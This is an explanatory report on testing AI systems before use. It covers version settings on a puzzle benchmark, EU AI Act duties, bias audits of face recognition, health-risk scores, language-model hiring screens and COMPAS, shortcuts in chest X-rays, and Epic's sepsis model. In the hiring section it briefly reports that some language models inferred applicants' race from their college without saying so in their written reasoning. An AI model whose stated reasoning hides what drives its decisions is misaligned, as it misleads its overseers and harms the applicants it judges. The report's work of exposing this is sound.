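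The calculation doesn't carry over directly to X-rays. An image with a million pixels would need a million columns, and with only 100,000 training images the matrix XᵀX has no inverse. Developers can apply similar measures to a smaller set of features, and some use them to build software that detects out-of-scope inputs. The chemists' approach is still useful to a buyer of the X-ray tool, who can ask how many of the training images came from patients and machines like their own. The other two forms leave this question out, and it matters because a manufacturer can declare an intended use for all adults when its training data hardly include anyone over 80.

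### Approving a version, with its settings

The written scope for the X-ray system included a release number and a threshold because the hospital's test results depend on both. At a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.30, the same model would give fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Language models have many more such settings, and these can matter more than the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a clear example. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and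 49.8% in the standard one.

The difference lies largely in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had pressed for something like this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software of the time discarded the model's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of a long record. Changing both settings raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

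OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it is right that its recommended settings are closer to how its products run. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use the standard setup, because it wants to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface. A buyer, however, needs the score for the setup its own staff will use.

Settings also interact. ARC Prize ran September's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. Someone who had tested only the adapted setup would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters, though it matters a lot in the standard setup. Readers can also easily lose track of which setup a score came from. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, and the 7.78% comes from the official setup that OpenAI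 complained about.

An approval for a language model should record the dated version, the effort level, how the software handles memory, the organisation's standing instructions to the model, and the tools and documents the model can access. If any of these changes, the earlier test results are for a different system, as they are when a vendor retrains a model with a new seed.

### Why general-purpose models strain this step

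The three established forms depend on someone knowing what the system learned from or what it is for. The buyer of a general-purpose language model usually knows neither. Developers publish little of their training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether a hospital's cases resemble the training data. The EU now requires makers of these models to publish a summary of the training content, but a summary isn't enough to compute a leverage. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a public test question was in the training data, so a right answer may come from memory.

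The range of uses is just as much of a problem. An average error has to be calculated over some mix of cases, and the same chatbot may be asked for a recipe and then about a drug dose. Wiesbrock and Großmann leave generative systems for later work.

The practical solution is to write the scope for one application instead of for the model. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to turn finished X-ray reports into plain-English letters. The scope could cover English-language reports on adult outpatients and require a radiologist to sign each letter. It could exclude any report that mentions suspected cancer and have a doctor write those letters. A tester can then have the model write letters from 300 past reports and count those that omit or change a finding.

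A high score on puzzles does not replace that test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a model with that weakness could write poor letters to patients.

### What EU law requires, and from when

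The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to state the system's intended purpose in the instructions for use. The instructions must also give the accuracy that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Providers must test the system against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the purpose. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, and the cybersecurity rules also cover adversarial inputs. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure that the data suit the intended purpose.

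None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for many of them, but an amendment in 2026 postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would probably include the X-ray tool, as a medical device

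Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give the EU more time.

Buyers can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that this happens when an organisation repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. For example, a hospital that used a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would have to declare the system's purpose and accuracy itself, even though it had never seen the model's training data.

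The Act also doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. Technical standards are meant to fill in much of the detail, and a system that conforms to them will count as compliant with the requirements they cover. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so for now buyers have to decide for themselves what accuracy to require.

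## Testing for systematic bias

A hospital that has followed the steps so far has a written scope and a pass mark, say 85% of cancers caught. The X-ray tool could reach that mark overall and still miss half the cancers in women under 50. To find out, a tester has to count errors separately for different groups of patients. The cause of uneven errors affects which groups to check and whether the tester can trust the answer key.

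### How bias gets into a system

The most familiar cause of systematic bias is training data with too few examples of some group. Training reduces total error, so a pattern that matters for only 2% of the examples has little influence on the finished model. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two public collections of faces that researchers used at the time were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a developer who tested on them would hardly have noticed the problem. More varied data can often fix this kind of bias. All three companies soon released new versions that cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points.

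Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two districts commit some offence in a year, and the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 5% and 2.5%. A model that learns from arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and its predictions will match the held-out test labels because those come from the same police.

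Systematic bias can arise without anyone being prejudiced. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues looked at patients with fairly reassuring readings of 92 to 96%. Blood tests showed that 11.7% of the Black patients had low oxygen, compared with 3.6% of the white patients. A model that learned to predict oximeter readings would repeat the error, however many Black patients its training data included. The remedy is to use a better measurement, such as a blood test, for at least a sample of cases.

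The third cause is a badly chosen target. The best-known case comes from American hospitals, which use software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such product in 2019, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

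The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, and race was not an input. But at the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had poorer access to it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that enrolling patients by illness instead would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

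They then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of its highest-risk patients were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the original model predicted its target well, but the target was the wrong one. A tester who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed the system for both groups. To find the bias, the tester would have needed a measure of health, which the software was not built to predict.

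### Setting up the test

The list of groups should include those that the law protects, those that the training data probably contains few examples of, and those whose inputs or labels might be less reliable, such as patients from a clinic with an older scanner. It should also include intersections of groups, such as Black women or men over 80. For example, if a system's error rate is 2% for Black men and white women but 10% for Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size, comparing by sex alone or by ethnicity alone will show no difference, because the average error rate is 6% for each sex and each ethnicity.

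Testing intersections of groups requires many cases. Measuring a 5% error rate to within three percentage points takes about 200 cases. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, so the tester needs about 4,800 cases, and many more if the error can occur only in the few patients who have cancer. The tester usually has to collect extra cases from the small groups and accept a less precise estimate for some of them.

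The tester then chooses which type of error to compare across groups. For the X-ray tool, the worst mistake is a missed cancer, so the tester should compare the share of cancers missed in each group. For fraud detection, the worst mistake may be a false accusation, so the tester should compare false positive rates, the share of honest people the system flags. Overall accuracy counts both types of error together, so a group can have average accuracy even when nearly all of its errors are the harmful kind.

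Finally, the tester should measure bias at the threshold that staff will use, because a bias may be very large at one threshold and undetectable at another. Summary scores such as AUC combine results from every possible threshold, including many that nobody would choose.

### The British police's face search

UK police search for unknown suspects by comparing an image, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones above a threshold. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the system's first published independent test.

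The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test for bias in facial recognition software. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between six groups by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of these searches and second in two, and it failed to process the image in the other. Results were almost identical for every group.

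Someone who stopped there would have called the system nearly perfect and free of bias. But those searches can't show what happens when the person isn't in the database. With no threshold, the software then always returns somebody, and that person may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's own photograph, and counted how often anyone scored above the threshold:

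| Threshold | Correct matches, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects but only 0.4% for Black men, so almost all of these false positives involved women. At 0.90, a test of this size found no false positives, but the rate of missed matches now differed by group. The system identified 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Raising the threshold protects innocent people in the database, but the police will fail to identify more of the people they are looking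 for.

Suppose only one in five of an officer's searches is for someone in the database. With the rates at 0.80, 28% of the searches for Black women that return a candidate would be for a woman who isn't in the database. For white subjects, the figure would be about 0.2%.

The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% rate is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what a single false match would produce. News reports said the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, but one more false match for a white woman would have roughly halved that ratio.

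Each group's share of false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrests, of which Black women make up about 1% and white men 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 29%. Without a threshold, the figures would be 4% and 47%. Black women's share is much smaller than in the balanced test, but still several times their share of arrests.

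### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change the following month.

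The complaint is serious, because losing a lead may leave a rape unsolved. But the number of possible matches is a poor measure of what the police lost, since it includes false matches as well as true ones. The laboratory's figures don't explain the drop either. If police images had scored like the test images, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lowered the share from 56% to about 51%. Even raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 would have lowered the share only to about 32%. Real searches evidently differ a lot from the test. Perhaps blurred camera images give low scores even to true matches, or perhaps many of the lost leads were wrong. The police could have found out by following up a few hundred of the searches that returned someone only at the lower threshold and counting how many had found the right person.

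They could also have tried a threshold in between. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of correct matches and cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. It is not known whether it would have worked as well on police images, or which thresholds the police actually used. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, refused to disclose the current one. However, the *Summary* puts correct matches at over 99% at the operational setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results.

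More recent figures are also consistent with a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article about a police inspectorate report, states that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match.

The government's main defence is that trained operators and investigating officers check every match. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results can't show how many errors those people catch. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. That is only mildly reassuring, because the inspectors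 also found that police don't always log their use of the system.

Outside scrutiny of the bias came late. Ministers knew of it in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it only in late November 2025, and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

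A replacement was due in 2026 but was delayed. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says that forces will be able to roll out a new algorithm "from next year" and describes it as proven to be "without bias".

The evidence for that is good, but only for certain thresholds and for images of similar quality. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new software on the same volunteers. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the software's own scale, it made no errors of either kind for any group. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At 7727, which is far stricter than the police would need on images like these, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The volunteers' photographs were in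 focus and generally of good quality, though the lighting varied, and the laboratory warns that images of different quality may require a different threshold. The police therefore need to repeat the test on images from real cases before they choose a threshold. They should also include the threshold in the written scope, so that nobody can change it without a new test.

### Looking for groups nobody named

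The laboratory knew to compare women with men because people had complained about face recognition for years. But a model can also do badly on groups that nobody has thought to check. In 2019 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, but 0.77 for those without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis, and breakdowns by age, sex or ethnicity are not designed to reveal this.

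A tester can search for groups with high error rates by marking each test case as right or wrong and training a small decision tree to predict the mark from all recorded details, such as age, clinic, machine, time of day and image brightness. One branch might cover images from clinic B taken after 6 pm, with an error rate of 24%. For images or text with few recorded details, software can cluster similar cases and list the clusters with the most errors. An expert should also review a sample of the errors, because relevant details, such as the presence of a chest drain, may not be recorded.

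Searches for groups with high error rates find many whose rates are high only by chance. If a system has a 10% error rate for every group and 200 groups of 50 cases are checked, about five groups will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance alone. Any result from such a search therefore needs to be confirmed on new cases.

The same caution applies when the tester names the groups in advance but compares many of them. The police test included 12 main comparisons, and a difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.4%. Women overall had a higher false positive rate than men, but chance alone would produce a difference that large 2.5% of the time, so it doesn't meet the stricter standard. The differences by ethnicity, and between Black women and Black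 men, meet it easily. The laboratory considered such corrections unnecessary in this case, and the main conclusions don't depend on them.

Ratios between extreme groups need similar care. CaraComp cites research that compared false match rates by region, sex and age in what was then the best-performing face recognition system. The rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. With dozens of groups, the ratio between the highest and lowest rates will usually be large. A buyer learns more from the actual rate for each group the system will be used on.

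No search can find a group that is missing from the test data. If the test set has no patients with pacemakers, the tester has to think of including them and then find some.

### Paired applications

The methods described so far need a right answer for each case, but in hiring there often isn't one, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers can still test for bias by sending out pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. No one had to judge who deserved the job, because any consistent difference within the pairs must come from the names.

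*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and built four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They showed each model one applicant at a time and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They set the models to give their most likely answer rather than a randomly sampled one.

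Only the pairs with a split decision count. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The white applicant alone got a yes in 953 of them, and the Black applicant alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the split decisions would divide about evenly, and luck would almost never produce an imbalance this large. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, with gaps of up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

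Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed models from copying the bias in their data to overcorrecting it, and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants to 0.61 points against them, and then to no clear gap in GPT-5.4-mini. But the study included only one model from 2023 and didn't test any of the training methods, so the explanation remains a guess.

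Names can affect many decisions even when the gap is small. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, gave split decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one. Most of these decisions cancel out in the average, but in each one somebody would have lost an interview because of a name. A tester should report the number of split decisions alongside the gap.

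The prompt was also much simpler than a real hiring process. It gave the job title, employer, location and date, but it didn't describe the work or limit how many applicants the model could accept. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used more realistic prompts, which included details about the company and its culture and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The difference in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female applicants. An instruction to avoid bias, which had worked with simple prompts, no longer removed it. Some models also inferred race from the college an applicant had attended, without revealing this in their written reasoning.

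The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested language models that rank résumés by how closely they resemble a job description. These models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests, although they were newer than GPT-3.5-turbo. An employer therefore can't rely on a published study for the direction of the bias, let alone its size. It has to run the pairs through its own prompt, with its own job advertisements and usual shortlist length. It also has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

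The legal risk is growing too. Gao and colleagues cite a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that the hiring-software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Paired audits miss an important kind of bias, in which a criterion applied equally to everyone rejects more people from one group. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. It will treat Emily and Lakisha alike, and Emily and James alike, so it will pass the audit. But if more women than men have taken time off to raise children, it will reject more women. To catch this, the employer also has to compare how often real applicants from each group get through, and then ask whether the criterion that causes a difference is relevant to the job.

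### When two reasonable measures conflict

In 2016 ProPublica examined the errors of COMPAS, the arrest-prediction score, in Broward County. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a high score meant about the same thing regardless of race. Among defendants marked as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

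Both sets of figures are correct. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while the company compared predictive values, the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the two depend on each other. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the condition, let V be the predictive value, and let M be the share of true cases that the system misses. Then:

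false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − M)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups, but the groups' base rates differ, then its false positive rates must also differ. In Broward County, the base rates of recidivism were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. Suppose the system has equal error rates, catching 80% of true cases and wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else:

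- In the first group, it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time.
- In the second group, it flags 160 correctly and 160 wrongly, so a flag is right only 50% of the time.

To make a flag equally reliable in both groups while still catching 80% of cases, the system could wrongly flag only 40 people in the second group. Its false positive rate would then be 5% in that group and 20% in the first, so an innocent person in the first group would be four times as likely to be flagged. Retraining can't remove this conflict unless it makes the system perfect or equalises the base rates, although greater accuracy does shrink the differences. The conflict didn't arise in the new police algorithm's test because, at the right thresholds, the algorithm made no errors.

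The tester should first ask what happens to the people the system flags. If a flag leads to punishment or suspicion, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because it measures how often innocent people in each group are flagged. If the system provides something helpful, such as extra nursing, the tester should look first at the share of people in need it misses. Predictive value matters most when someone reads the score as a probability and acts on it. A doctor who treats all patients with a score of 30% alike needs that score to mean the same probability for all of them.

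Before the test, the organisation should write down which measure it will use and the largest difference between groups it will accept, because once it has the results it will be tempted to pick whichever measure looks best. The report should still give all three measures for every group, plus the base rates and the number of cases, so that people who would have chosen a different measure can check the results against it.

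The base rates need checking too. In Broward County they are based on arrests, not crimes, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect where police patrol. If so, equal predictive values would only show that the score predicts police behaviour equally well for both groups. Correcting for this requires independent evidence about who offended.

Developers can sometimes equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold. This may be illegal, as American law has banned different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991. Separate thresholds also require data on each person's group, and they don't improve the weaker predictions. Before using them, the organisation should find out why the system is less accurate for one group, and whether better data, better labels or a different target would help. If the difference in error rates still exceeds the limit it set,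 the organisation can exclude the affected cases from the system's scope and have people decide them, provided that those people make fewer harmful errors and the excluded group doesn't wait longer for a decision.

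## Testing outside the training conditions

A hospital can test the X-ray tool on every group of its own patients and still know little about how well it would work at the hospital across town, where the machines are different and the patients may be sicker. Even at the first hospital, conditions will have changed in three years. These are all distribution shifts, but different kinds call for different remedies.

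### How conditions can change

Let P(x, y) be how often an input x and a right answer y occur together. There are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Sometimes only P(x), the mix of inputs, changes. Suppose a company trains a transcription program on audiobooks and then uses it in a call centre. The right transcript of any recording is the same as before, but few of the training recordings had crackling lines or two people talking at once. The remedy is to train on recordings that do. Software can often detect this kind of shift before anyone has labelled new cases, because the inputs differ from the training data.

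The base rate, P(y), can also change while ill people and healthy people each look the same as before. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who are not). Among 1,000 people of whom 20% are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69%, are right. If only 2% are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and just 16% of its alarms are right. The test itself hasn't changed. Rearranging Chouldechova's formula gives a simple rule:

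odds that an alarm is right = odds of illness × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which takes them from 1:4 to 9:4 in one population and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the other. A hospital that knows its own base rate can do this calculation before buying a system. The AUC won't show the problem because it depends only on how the system ranks ill people against healthy ones.

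A change in P(y given x), the relation between input and outcome, is the hardest to deal with. A patient who suddenly lost their sense of smell in 2019 probably had a cold or a sinus problem, but by April 2020 the same symptom pointed strongly to Covid-19. A model trained on 2019 records would have kept predicting the earlier causes, and a check on the inputs might have found nothing unusual about any single patient. Detecting this kind of shift requires new cases with known outcomes.

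### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A system is especially likely to fail in a new place if it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer only in its training data, such as the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

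The base rates explain this. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, would correctly order 73% of random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. Another 25% of pairs would be ties, which count as half right, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set.

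The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Possible clues include the small markers that technicians use to show left and right, whose style varies between hospitals. The printed word "portable" that Rudin mentioned is a similar clue.

To test whether the difference in base rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets with controlled rates. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on images from those hospitals rose, but its score on the Indiana images did not.

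The original network ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within either of the hospitals it had trained on, where its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its overall AUC fell in Indiana only because it could no longer gain from telling the two training hospitals apart, which had no clinical value. Networks trained at a single hospital did lose some accuracy elsewhere. The AUC of one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, and that of one trained at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. The Indiana figures are much less certain, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

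The same problem appeared in a more extreme form two years later, early in the pandemic, when several teams reported networks that could detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken all their Covid images from one source and all their other images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 Covid images, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 other images from NIH. The system lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

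DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what the networks used. Pasting in a left-right marker of the style more common among Covid images raised the predicted odds of Covid more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections stood or lay differently. Simpler models had the same weakness. So did networks trained on the Spanish images, even though the Covid and non-Covid images came from the same region.

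Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can detect a patient's sex from X-rays taken almost anywhere, so if more men than women have Covid at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relies partly on sex to predict Covid will also do well at the new hospital. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

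A tester can also look for shortcuts by trying to predict the right answer from things that shouldn't matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray. Sharpness and contrast predicted which X-rays were Covid cases in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A buyer can ask the developer to run the simplest version of this test, predicting the diagnosis from the hospital, machine and date alone. If that gives an AUC well above 0.5, the system's own score on the pooled data is probably inflated.

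### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic released a model in 2018 that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a thorough external validation. External validation means testing a finished system on data from a place, time or population not included in the data used to build it.

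In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model outside its training conditions. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

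The hospital's alerts went off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18% of the total) and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. In many of those cases, doctors had already started treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

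Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, which is a fair point in the model's favour. But a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and since the AUC covers every threshold, changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. Epic also denied that the model was secret, because hospitals that buy it can see the full formula, though outsiders still could not.

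The dispute over the definition of sepsis is harder to settle because the two sides measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a doctor intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those American public health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. Singh granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

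Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, kept the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
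| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model's inputs include treatments such as antibiotics, so it could give a high score because a doctor had already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data encode doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. This shortcut works at every hospital because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so another hospital that repeated Epic's test with Epic's definition could have confirmed the good score. Testers can find the fault only if they check what staff knew when the alert went off.

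The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A change in the rate of sepsis would not by itself change the AUC, so patients with sepsis must have been harder to distinguish from those without it at these hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 studies, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Average results for all five Epic models in the review were below the company's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its older models.

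### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. The model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection. A spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

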